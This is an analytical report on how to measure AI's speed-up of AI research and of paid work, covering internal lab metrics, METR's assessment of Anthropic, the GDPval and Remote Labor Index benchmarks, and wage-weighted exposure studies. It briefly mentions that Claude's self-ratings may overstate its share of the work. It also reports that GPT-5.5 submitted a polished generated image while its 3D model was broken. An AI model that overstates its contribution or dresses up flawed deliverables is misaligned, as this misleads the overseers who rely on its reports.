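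The researchers' own valuation was much lower than any of these. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, the agents raise each person's output by about two thirds. The question was hypothetical and the respondents work at the company that makes the agents, but their answers still suggest that 5.7 agent workdays add less than one researcher's worth of work.

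OpenAI's researchers also seem to bring fewer technical problems to their colleagues. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main support channels fell too, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where people asked these questions instead. Nobody at OpenAI had a reason to fake this decline, and answering the questions was real work that people had been doing.

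### Forty-five times as much code

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Infobae covered the filing in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*.

Code volume has the same weakness as token volume, and for agents the two are nearly the same measure, because an agent writes code by generating output tokens. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. The amount of research and legal work they did probably didn't grow by nearly as much.

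Line counts from 2024 and 2026 also aren't directly comparable. An engineer who fixes a bug by hand might change three lines. An agent might change the same three and add 200 lines of tests, which may be useful or may only repeat existing tests. People also write more code that they intend to throw away, such as a chart tool for one afternoon's experiment, because agents have removed most of the effort that used to limit how much they wrote. OpenAI publishes its own figures for lines changed, but says data on the amount of code is easy to gather and hard to interpret because nobody knows how it relates to research progress.

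Suppose, though, that every line was useful. The rest of the job would still limit the gain. If coding takes a share s of someone's time and becomes k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

For an engineer who spent half the day coding, s is 0.5. With k at 45, the job goes 1.96 times as fast. Infinitely fast coding would make it exactly twice as fast, so producing even more code would barely speed up the job unless AI also took over the meetings, the reviewing and the choice of what to build. OpenAI similarly expects the least automatable tasks in its own research to take a larger share of people's time and become the bottleneck.

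### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic has a better measure, an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude leads. The index rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The Rundown AI explains that Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

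Anthropic weights each task by human working time, so a thousand trivial requests can't outweigh one hard project. It also counts all of its research and development, while OpenAI's 46% covers only the tasks that people chose to give an agent. An agent could succeed on nearly half of its assignments and still do very little of a lab's work if people assigned it very little.

The drawback is that the ratings come partly from Claude. If Claude overstated its share of the work by the same amount every month, the index would be too high, but its trend would not change much. But Anthropic keeps replacing the model, and a new version may interpret "most of a task" differently from the old one. I would be surprised if that explained the whole rise from under 1% to 26%, though it could easily explain several points.

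Working time also doesn't reliably measure importance. Choosing which idea to pursue may take an afternoon and determine the next six months of work, and OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output tokens. This is a reason for caution about extending the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near full automation plausible by the end of that year. However, the first 26% presumably contains the work that was easiest to hand over.

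### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these records shows whether the company's models are improving any faster. METR tried to find out by keeping a small team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free tokens but no payment.

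METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the index that Naam used. METR estimates that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

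The interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent speed-up is an artefact. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

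Counting Anthropic's unreleased models makes it hard to argue that the company made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, which Mowshowitz notes one could argue from the public models alone. Including the unreleased models also raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The measured pace is 1.9 times the old one, so on the simplest reading AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and would alone have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. The 80% is a judgement rather than a measurement because nobody ran Anthropic without Claude for comparison.

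AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted the qualifier "on well-specified tasks". The qualifier matters because AECI consists of benchmark scores. If those scores are far ahead of the models' performance on real work, as internal records at OpenAI and Google suggest, a doubling in the scores' growth rate may mean a smaller change in what the models can do for an employer.

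### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe in general terms what they covered.

Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend but not most of the evidence behind METR's overall judgement, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz infers that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

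One redaction concerned Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said a figure above two was plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

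METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed low catastrophic risks, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

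### Google's steady trend

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. It also finds that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that the company credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. AI therefore made about 12% of changes alone, which is a reason to read Anthropic's 90% figure with care.

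Anthropic and Google may really differ, since Anthropic may use its agents more heavily or have better ones. The measurements also differed, because Google asked whether its whole research process had sped up, while METR looked for a change in the slope of benchmark scores and then judged how much of it to credit to AI. Google's position may also be shifting. In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior figure at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

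## Expert-graded tasks and paid freelance projects

OpenAI and Anthropic relied on AI models to rate much of the work in their internal records. In two public tests from October 2025, human judges instead compare an AI's finished work with a professional's work on the same request. Neither test counts tokens or measures difficulty in hours. In February 2026, the best score was 74% on one test and 4% on the other.

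### Professional tasks in GDPval

OpenAI named its GDPval test after gross domestic product. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) chose tasks from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it selected the occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. People in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Each occupation counts equally, regardless of its total wages, unlike in the wage-weighted studies in the next section.

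Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product made by a person. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a price quote in Excel. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. OpenAI priced each task by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. The 220 tasks it has published average 404 minutes of work and $361.

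Other professionals from the same occupation see the request and rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which takes over an hour per comparison. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which graders judged its work as good as or better than the human's. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok's work occasionally included its name.

In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 39%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI. Ties made up 14 points of that score.

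Comparable scores for the newest models are scarce. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes pointed out in October. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which an AI judge compares the models' work with each other. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored about the same on this version (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These scores rank the models but don't measure how often each one matches a professional.

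### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) mostly from projects that clients had already paid for. The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After review, 240 projects remained, including some the researchers had found elsewhere online. One project, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of its features, took the freelancer 60 hours. Another was an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments.

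The freelancers reported that projects cost $633 and took 28.9 hours on average, with medians of $200 and 11.5 hours. The averages come to about $22 an hour, compared with $54 for the GDPval tasks, so an AI has to beat a much lower hourly price.

The RLI leaves out work that involves talking to clients, working in a team or waiting to see results, such as search engine optimisation. It also leaves out content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects. This makes the RLI a harder test than a random sample of freelance work.

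Three trained evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote. The AI passes if its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did and a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

The best agent in the first round, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%), worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. GPT-5 passed 1.7%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36%, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and corrupted or empty files in 18%.

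By July 2026 the best automation rate was more than six times as high. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's score was first reported as 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could grade before the US government restricted access to the model. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the remaining projects. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so today's best models would probably score higher.

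Some of the improvement came from a better setup. The early agents had one hour per project, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with a longer time limit and added software, so better models probably account for most of the rise since then.

### Why the same models scored so differently

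The table compares scores on the two tests. The RLI scores for the two GPT models come from the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

| Model | GDPval | RLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| Best model in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 ran at its highest reasoning setting on GDPval and at a medium setting on the RLI, but that is unlikely to explain a 28-fold difference.

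File formats are probably the main reason AI does worse on RLI than on GDPval. A typical GDPval task ends in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, and even then GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. When OpenAI told it to convert its files to images and inspect them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. RLI projects often end in a video, a 3D model or a piece of music, where a visible or audible flaw can ruin the product. The early agents also lacked the right tools. Some worked on Linux computers that can't run Photoshop, and others had to use a video generator that often got text wrong.

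The kind of work seems to explain the gap between GDPval and RLI results better than project length does. The average RLI project takes a person about four times as long as a GDPval task, and on GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But on the RLI, the success rate is flat or rises slightly as projects get longer. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe music that a skilled professional could write down quickly. This is why the Center for AI Safety doesn't calculate time horizons from its results.

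GDPval and RLI both supply all the information a task needs, which makes both scores higher than they would be in an ordinary office. Because the tests share this feature, it explains less of the gap between them. The inputs do differ in kind, since a GDPval task may come with a price list, while an RLI project may come with photographs of a flat and a scanned floor plan that the agent has to interpret.

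GDPval and the RLI treat near-misses differently. On GDPval, usable work loses if the grader prefers the human version. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic and thought the model's work was better in 23%. The remaining half or so were acceptable but weaker than the human work. The RLI penalizes small flaws less, because a client might accept slightly less polished work, but it gives no credit for completing most of a project. If an agent had an 80% chance of getting each part of the earbuds project right, independently of the others, it would get the earbuds model and all five animations right only 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

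### What an accepted result costs

Both tests record human prices, so they can show whether an AI would save money. Suppose an attempt costs a, checking it costs r, and a share s of attempts succeed. If the employer keeps trying until one succeeds,

cost per accepted result = (a + r) / s

This is the cost per correct answer that Gao and colleagues proposed, with checking added. The 220 GDPval tasks give real numbers. The human price, H, is $361, and checking takes an expert 109 minutes, or $86. Patwardhan and colleagues report how many times cheaper than a person each model was, and dividing $361 by that ratio gives the cost of an attempt. For GPT-5 it was about $0.76, so an accepted result cost

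(0.76 + 86) / 0.39 = $222

An employer may prefer to try the model once and have a person do the task if it fails. That costs a + r + (1 − s)H. The table shows both methods.

| Model | Success rate | Cost of an attempt | Keep trying | Try once, then use a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $689 | $402 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $297 | $342 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $222 | $307 |

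GPT-4o's tokens cost a five-thousandth of the human price, but using the model still lost money. Each attempt cost seven cents in tokens and $86 in expert time, and seven out of eight attempts failed.

Both methods have the same break-even point. Setting (a + r)/s below H, or a + r + (1 − s)H below H, gives

s > (a + r) / H

For GPT-5, the threshold is 86.76/361, or 24%. When tokens are this cheap, the threshold is almost equal to the cost of checking the work divided by the cost of having a human do it. Doubling wages would double both costs and barely change the threshold. So if work takes a quarter as long to check as to do, a model has to succeed about a quarter of the time.

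More recent models may use more expensive tokens, but checking still accounts for most of the cost. At a 74% success rate and $10 an attempt, an accepted result would cost $130. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra on its index at about 15% of the cost per task. Cutting the $10 to $1.50 in the same proportion would lower the cost of an accepted result to $118. Halving the checking time instead would lower it to $72.

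The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A model that misunderstood the request may do so again, which would raise the cost. Patwardhan and colleagues expect the cost to be lower than the formula gives, because the professional can correct the instructions and check later attempts faster. They acknowledge that the calculation leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. About 3% of GPT-5's losses, or nearly 2% of all its attempts, were catastrophic. If reviewers missed one in ten of these, and each of those cost $10,000 to fix, the average cost per attempt would rise by about $18, more than twenty times the token bill.

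The same reasoning applies to the RLI. The average attempt in the first round cost $2.34, so 240 attempts would have cost $562. Manus completed $1,720 of work, about three times the token cost. The difference leaves $4.83 to check each attempt, and evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes, so anyone whose time costs more than about $25 an hour would have lost money. Evaluators also had the freelancer's version to compare with, which a client wouldn't have.

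The RLI's measure of savings, autoflation, leaves out the cost of checking the work and of failed attempts. It compares the human price with the cost of a successful AI attempt, and counts no saving when every attempt fails. It is a reasonable estimate of how cheaply AI can produce the work, but a client can't know in advance which attempts will succeed.

Fable 5's success rate is much higher, but it had a budget of up to $150 per project. If every attempt used the full budget, each accepted project would cost $949 before checking, compared with the average freelance price of $633. The true cost is lower because the researchers set a limit that most projects wouldn't reach. To break even on projects of average value, each attempt would have to cost no more than about $100, including checking.

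### Objections and replies

Critics have objected to both tests' choice of tasks, for different reasons. GDPval covers 44 occupations and leaves out physical work, proprietary software and tasks that involve other people. Patwardhan and colleagues call it a "limited, initial cut" and plan to expand it. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that choosing tasks by share of GDP is a mistake, because AI's first trillion dollars of revenue will come from a few fields such as chip design and finance. The best model scored 12% on their test of those fields. Their selection suits a forecast of AI companies' revenue, but GDPval's broader one is more useful for judging when AI can do ordinary jobs.

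Evidence also suggests that AI's fast progress on GDPval extends beyond the benchmark's 44 occupations. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. They found that AI mostly improves across many tasks at once, rather than jumping ahead on a few. The tasks are all text-based, however, so the results provide little evidence about the design and video work in the RLI.

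Mazeika and colleagues defend their choice of projects for the RLI by showing that these take people about as long as a random sample of Upwork jobs. They accept that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people on the kinds of work they excluded.

A second group of objections concerns interaction, since neither benchmark measures whether a model would ask the right question. Agents on the RLI were told "Do not ask any questions", whereas a freelancer unsure which room to redesign would message the client. GDPval is also a single exchange. The RLI team replies that the brief and files should be enough to complete each project because the freelancer supplied them. OpenAI tested the effect of missing context by cutting GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out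 what was missing.

Epoch AI ran a more realistic test using its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Models had to find the context themselves, and staff judged them by the standards they apply to colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November Epoch AI tested the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard for an employee.

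Some GDPval tasks may also become easier over time. Over half rely on web research, and Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% are set at a date that has since passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which a newer model can do with hindsight. This may have contributed to the rise in scores from 48% to 74%, but 5% of the tasks can't explain much of it.

Graders also disagree. On GDPval, two experts judging the same work agreed 71% of the time. Each model's score averages nine comparisons per task, which largely cancels out random disagreement but would not remove a shared preference for attractive formatting. On the RLI, evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time, because they would both fail nearly everything. The researchers' own checks are better evidence that the grades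 are reliable. They reviewed every pass, and when they regraded 50 randomly chosen projects, they found no work that evaluators had wrongly failed. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves and flaws become harder to spot.

Replacing the graders with AI would make the tests cheaper, but it doesn't yet work for measuring absolute performance. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched human verdicts on older models but overrated newer ones. It gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate from human graders, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, more than twice the rate from human graders. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while its 3D model was untextured and misshapen. Noticing this requires opening the 3D file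 in the right program, which agents still do poorly. The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order.

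## From exposed tasks to wages: four studies of jobs AI could affect

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index grade finished work by hand, which is too slow to cover a whole economy. Economists instead take a government list of the tasks in each occupation and judge from the descriptions whether AI could help. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that meet the study's rule for whether AI could help. Because nobody has to run a model on the tasks, the method can cover a whole workforce, but it can't show whether the model would have done them properly.

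### Rating 19,265 tasks in 2023

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the ratings that most later studies use. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI. They started from a US Department of Labor database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks, such as emailing confirmations to an online shop's customers.

Their rule was that a task is exposed if AI could at least halve the time a person needs for it, at equal quality. Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. Each task got one of three labels:

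- E0: AI would not save that much time, or would make the work worse.
- E1: a chatbot alone could halve the time.
- E2: a chatbot alone could not, but software built on top of one could.

The researchers combined the labels into three scores. α counts only E1 tasks, β adds E2 tasks at half weight, and ζ counts both at full weight. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1 and four are E2, α is 20%, β is 40% and ζ is 60%.

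The human raters were the researchers and contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. An early version of GPT-4 also rated the tasks. Most of the human raters had never done the jobs, and they often rated a general activity without knowing which occupation it belonged to. For example, both casino cashiers and online merchants carry out financial transactions, but only the cashier has to be there in person.

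People and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of tasks when judging whether a chatbot alone would be enough. That is not much better than chance, because both found about 15% of tasks exposed, and two raters who picked their 15% at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22, though it rose to 0.65 for the broader question that includes extra software.

The best-known result, which uses β, is that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. On the human ratings, the share of workers with over half their tasks exposed was 3% by α and 49% by ζ, so the result depends mostly on how much weight to give software that nobody had yet built. Better-paid jobs were generally more exposed, the reverse of what earlier studies of machine learning had found.

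These numbers are now out of date because they reflect what a few people and one model thought in early 2023, before agents could browse the web or work through a job in many steps. Eloundou and colleagues didn't forecast when companies would adopt the technology or distinguish tasks on which AI would help a worker from tasks on which it would replace one.

### What wage weighting adds

Counting tasks or workers equally hides how much employers pay for the work. Suppose one occupation employs 100,000 people at $100,000 a year, and 30% of their work is exposed, meaning AI could speed it up. Another employs 400,000 people at $30,000, and 5% of their work is exposed. Average exposure is 17.5% if the two occupations count equally and 10% if all workers count equally. Wage weighting counts each occupation in proportion to its total pay, $10 billion and $12 billion, and gives 16.4%. It also gives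 the amount employers pay for the exposed work, $3.6 billion a year.

A token count can't show how much a task is worth to employers. Measured in tokens, OpenAI had capacity for far more translators than there was text to translate, while a wage-weighted study counts translation once, at what employers pay for it. A dollar of wages is also the same unit for a translator and a programmer, which isn't true of a token. A new tokeniser changes token counts but not wages.

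### Acemoglu's ten-year sum

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used wage-weighted exposure to estimate how much AI would raise productivity. He relied on a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a fall in costs in one part of the economy raises total productivity by roughly that part's share of the economy times the percentage saved. For example, halving a cost that makes up 2% of the economy raises total productivity by about 1%.

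His calculation, which first circulated in 2024, multiplies three numbers:

productivity gain = exposed share × share worth automating × cost saving

The exposed share is 19.9%, from the 2023 ratings weighted by wages. The share worth automating is 23%, because AI has to be cheaper than the worker as well as capable. Together they give 4.6% of tasks. The cost saving starts from two experiments with workers, which suggested an average saving of 27% in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost of these tasks, so the overall saving is 14.4%. The result is

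0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years, less than 0.07% a year. This is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

Each input is open to challenge. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a company may have to build a separate system for each use, while a language model can do many different jobs on one subscription. The 27% comes from tools that are now several generations old. Acemoglu thought 0.66% was probably too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easier for AI than most. In June 2026 he still expected companies to profitably automate only about 5% of tasks, raising TFP by about 0.55% and GDP by 1% to 1.5% (Lichtenberg 2026).

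### The sum with newer inputs

In late 2025, Anthropic published a newer estimate of the time AI saves. It had Claude read 100,000 of its users' conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude estimated that using AI cut the time by 80%.

Replacing 27% with 80% in Acemoglu's calculation raises the overall saving from 14.4% to about 43%, and the ten-year gain from 0.66% to about 2%. But the 80% is probably too high, because it leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the work after the conversation ends, and because people tend to bring Claude the tasks it is good at. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, Claude's time estimates correlated with the recorded times nearly as well as the developers' own estimates did, but Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones.

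Claude also fails at some of the tasks, and when Anthropic later accounted for these failures, its estimate of the productivity gain fell by about half, The Decoder reports. Claude succeeded on roughly 60% of API tasks under an hour and about 45% of tasks over five hours. Halving the time saved to 40% lowers the ten-year gain to about 1%.

The table shows how much each input matters.

| Inputs | Tasks affected, by wages | Overall cost saving | Ten-year TFP gain |
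|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's original | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 80% of time saved | 4.6% | 43% | 2.0% |
| The same, halved for failures | 4.6% | 21% | 1.0% |
| All exposed tasks worth automating | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| All exposed tasks, 80% of time saved | 19.9% | 43% | 8.5% |

The third row seems the most defensible update because it changes only the input for which there is new evidence and allows for failures. The share worth automating has probably risen too, but the first four rows all stay below 0.3% a year. Much higher figures require optimistic values for both the number of tasks and the saving on each.

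Anthropic's first estimate was much higher. Anthropic estimated that universal use of 2025 models would raise US labour productivity by 1.8% a year for ten years, and TFP by about 1.1% a year, about 17 times Acemoglu's figure. It measured savings in logarithms, so a task done in a fifth of the time counts as a gain of ln 5, or 1.61. Dividing ten years of 1.8% gains by 1.61 suggests that the tasks Anthropic observed make up about 11% of wages, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6%. Most of the 17-fold difference therefore comes from larger savings per task, and the rest from the number of tasks.

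Savings this large also strain the theorem, which is accurate only for small changes. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, assume that tasks complement each other, so making one of them cheap doesn't remove the need for the others. With their assumed value for this (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), and with labour as the only cost, the economy's unit cost is

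(0.89 + 0.11 × √0.2)² = 0.88

when 11% of the work takes a fifth of the time. Productivity then rises by about 13%, while the logarithmic version of the theorem gives 19%. A third of the gain disappears because the unchanged 89% of the work holds back the rest.

Korinek and colleagues, writing for the Anthropic Institute, present three scenarios instead of a single forecast and don't assign probabilities to them. In the modest scenario, US GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. It is 8.3% higher in the substantial scenario and 32% higher in the extreme one, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The scenarios differ in how many tasks AI affects, how widely companies use it, how much it saves per task, and how often it replaces people instead of assisting them.

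### The Iceberg Index

Acemoglu used wages to forecast productivity, while Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *The Iceberg Index*, used them to map where AI could already do some of the work. Their model covers 151 million US workers in 923 occupations and describes each occupation by its skills, from a list of more than 32,000. They classified over 13,000 AI tools by the same list. A skill counts as automatable if a language model can use existing tools for the relevant tasks, and the index adds up the wage value of those skills.

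For technology occupations such as software engineers and data scientists, the result is 2.2% of US wage value, about $211 billion, across 1.9 million workers. When Chopra and colleagues include administrative, financial and professional work, the result rises to 11.7%, about $1.2 trillion. They call the first figure the tip of the iceberg because AI use is most visible in technology jobs. Tennessee scores 1.3% on the technology index but 11.6% on the full index, because factories and logistics firms also employ many office workers.

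The two pairs of figures imply slightly different wage totals. If $211 billion is 2.2% of wages, the total is about $9.6 trillion, but if $1.2 trillion is 11.7%, the total is over $10 trillion. The 11.7% may be an average across states, which can differ from the national share.

The 11.7% also doesn't mean that AI could replace 11.7% of workers, because every job in an occupation can involve exposed skills even if AI couldn't do any of those jobs alone. Chopra and colleagues compare the index to an earthquake map, which marks risk zones without predicting when an earthquake will happen. Their rule for automatable skills leaves out cost. If only 23% of the exposed wage value were worth automating, as Acemoglu assumed, the $1.2 trillion would fall to about $280 billion.

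Chopra and colleagues validated the index in two ways, but neither tests the larger figure. They first checked whether workers move between occupations with similar skills, and the model recovered 85% of common career moves. This supports the description of occupations but doesn't involve AI. They then compared states' scores on the technology index with their use of Claude, and 69% of states fell into the same broad group on both. Over a third would do so by chance, so this is moderate support. The other $1 trillion, the paper's main finding, depends on the assumption that a skill AI can perform in one occupation transfers to another. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the index an upper bound.

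### Observed exposure

Anthropic's March 2026 measure replaces some of this judgment with records of use. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, looked at the tasks that AI could theoretically speed up and asked which ones people were already using Claude for at work.

A task counts towards their measure, observed exposure, only if it is feasible according to the 2023 ratings and enough work-related use of it appears in Claude's records. The minimum is 0.0025% of Claude's traffic, or about 100 queries, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). Fully automated use gets full weight, while use that assists a person gets half. The economists then average these weights across tasks, in proportion to the working time each task takes. If someone spends 40% of the day on a task that Claude automates, 30% on one where Claude assists and 30% on one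 that never appears in the records, observed exposure is 40% + 15% + 0%, or 55%.

The 2023 ratings put 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs within AI's reach, but observed exposure for the same group was 33%. Part of the gap comes from slow adoption, and part may come from generous ratings. The records also leave out people who use other companies' AI, so the 33% isn't an estimate of all AI use. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero.

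Massenkoff and McCrory then compared workers in the most exposed quarter with those who had no exposure. The unemployment gap between the two groups had barely changed since late 2022, and they calculate that they could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting new jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a drop that was barely statistically significant. Older workers showed no such drop. By July 2026, McCrory was saying that hiring of young workers for highly exposed roles had softened over the past year (Fortune, 2026).

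Occupations with 10 points more observed exposure had projected job growth 0.6 points lower in the US government's forecasts to 2034, while the 2023 ratings alone showed no such link. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, found that much of this result depends on who uses Claude. Computing and mathematical jobs account for 3.4% of US employment, 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business use. Reweighting the measure to match the workforce weakened the link with projected growth by 45%.

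They also rebuilt the measure with records from ten sources, including Microsoft's Copilot, and used each version to estimate how exposure had affected employment after 2022. Switching from Claude's consumer records to its business records reversed the sign of the estimate in every release. The underlying problem is that usage records cover only people who are working with AI. If a company replaces its translators with software from another firm, the translators stop generating conversations and the occupation looks less exposed.

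### What a wage total leaves out

Wage-weighted studies treat a job as a list of tasks and assume that the exposed tasks can be priced separately. Eloundou and colleagues warned that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if a list of tasks were a poor description of how people work. A manager's list might include writing reports and holding meetings, but the reports may be useful only because the manager learned in the meetings what to put in them.

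Which tasks AI takes over matters as much as how many. Korinek and colleagues cite the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that automating an occupation's simpler tasks raises the expertise and pay of the remaining job, while automating its expert tasks lowers both. A bookkeeper who no longer types in receipts may be paid more, while one whose software now makes the difficult judgments may not. Pay could therefore rise in one job with 40% exposure and fall in another. Employment in a job might also hold up until AI can do every task in it, if even the last remaining task needs a person.

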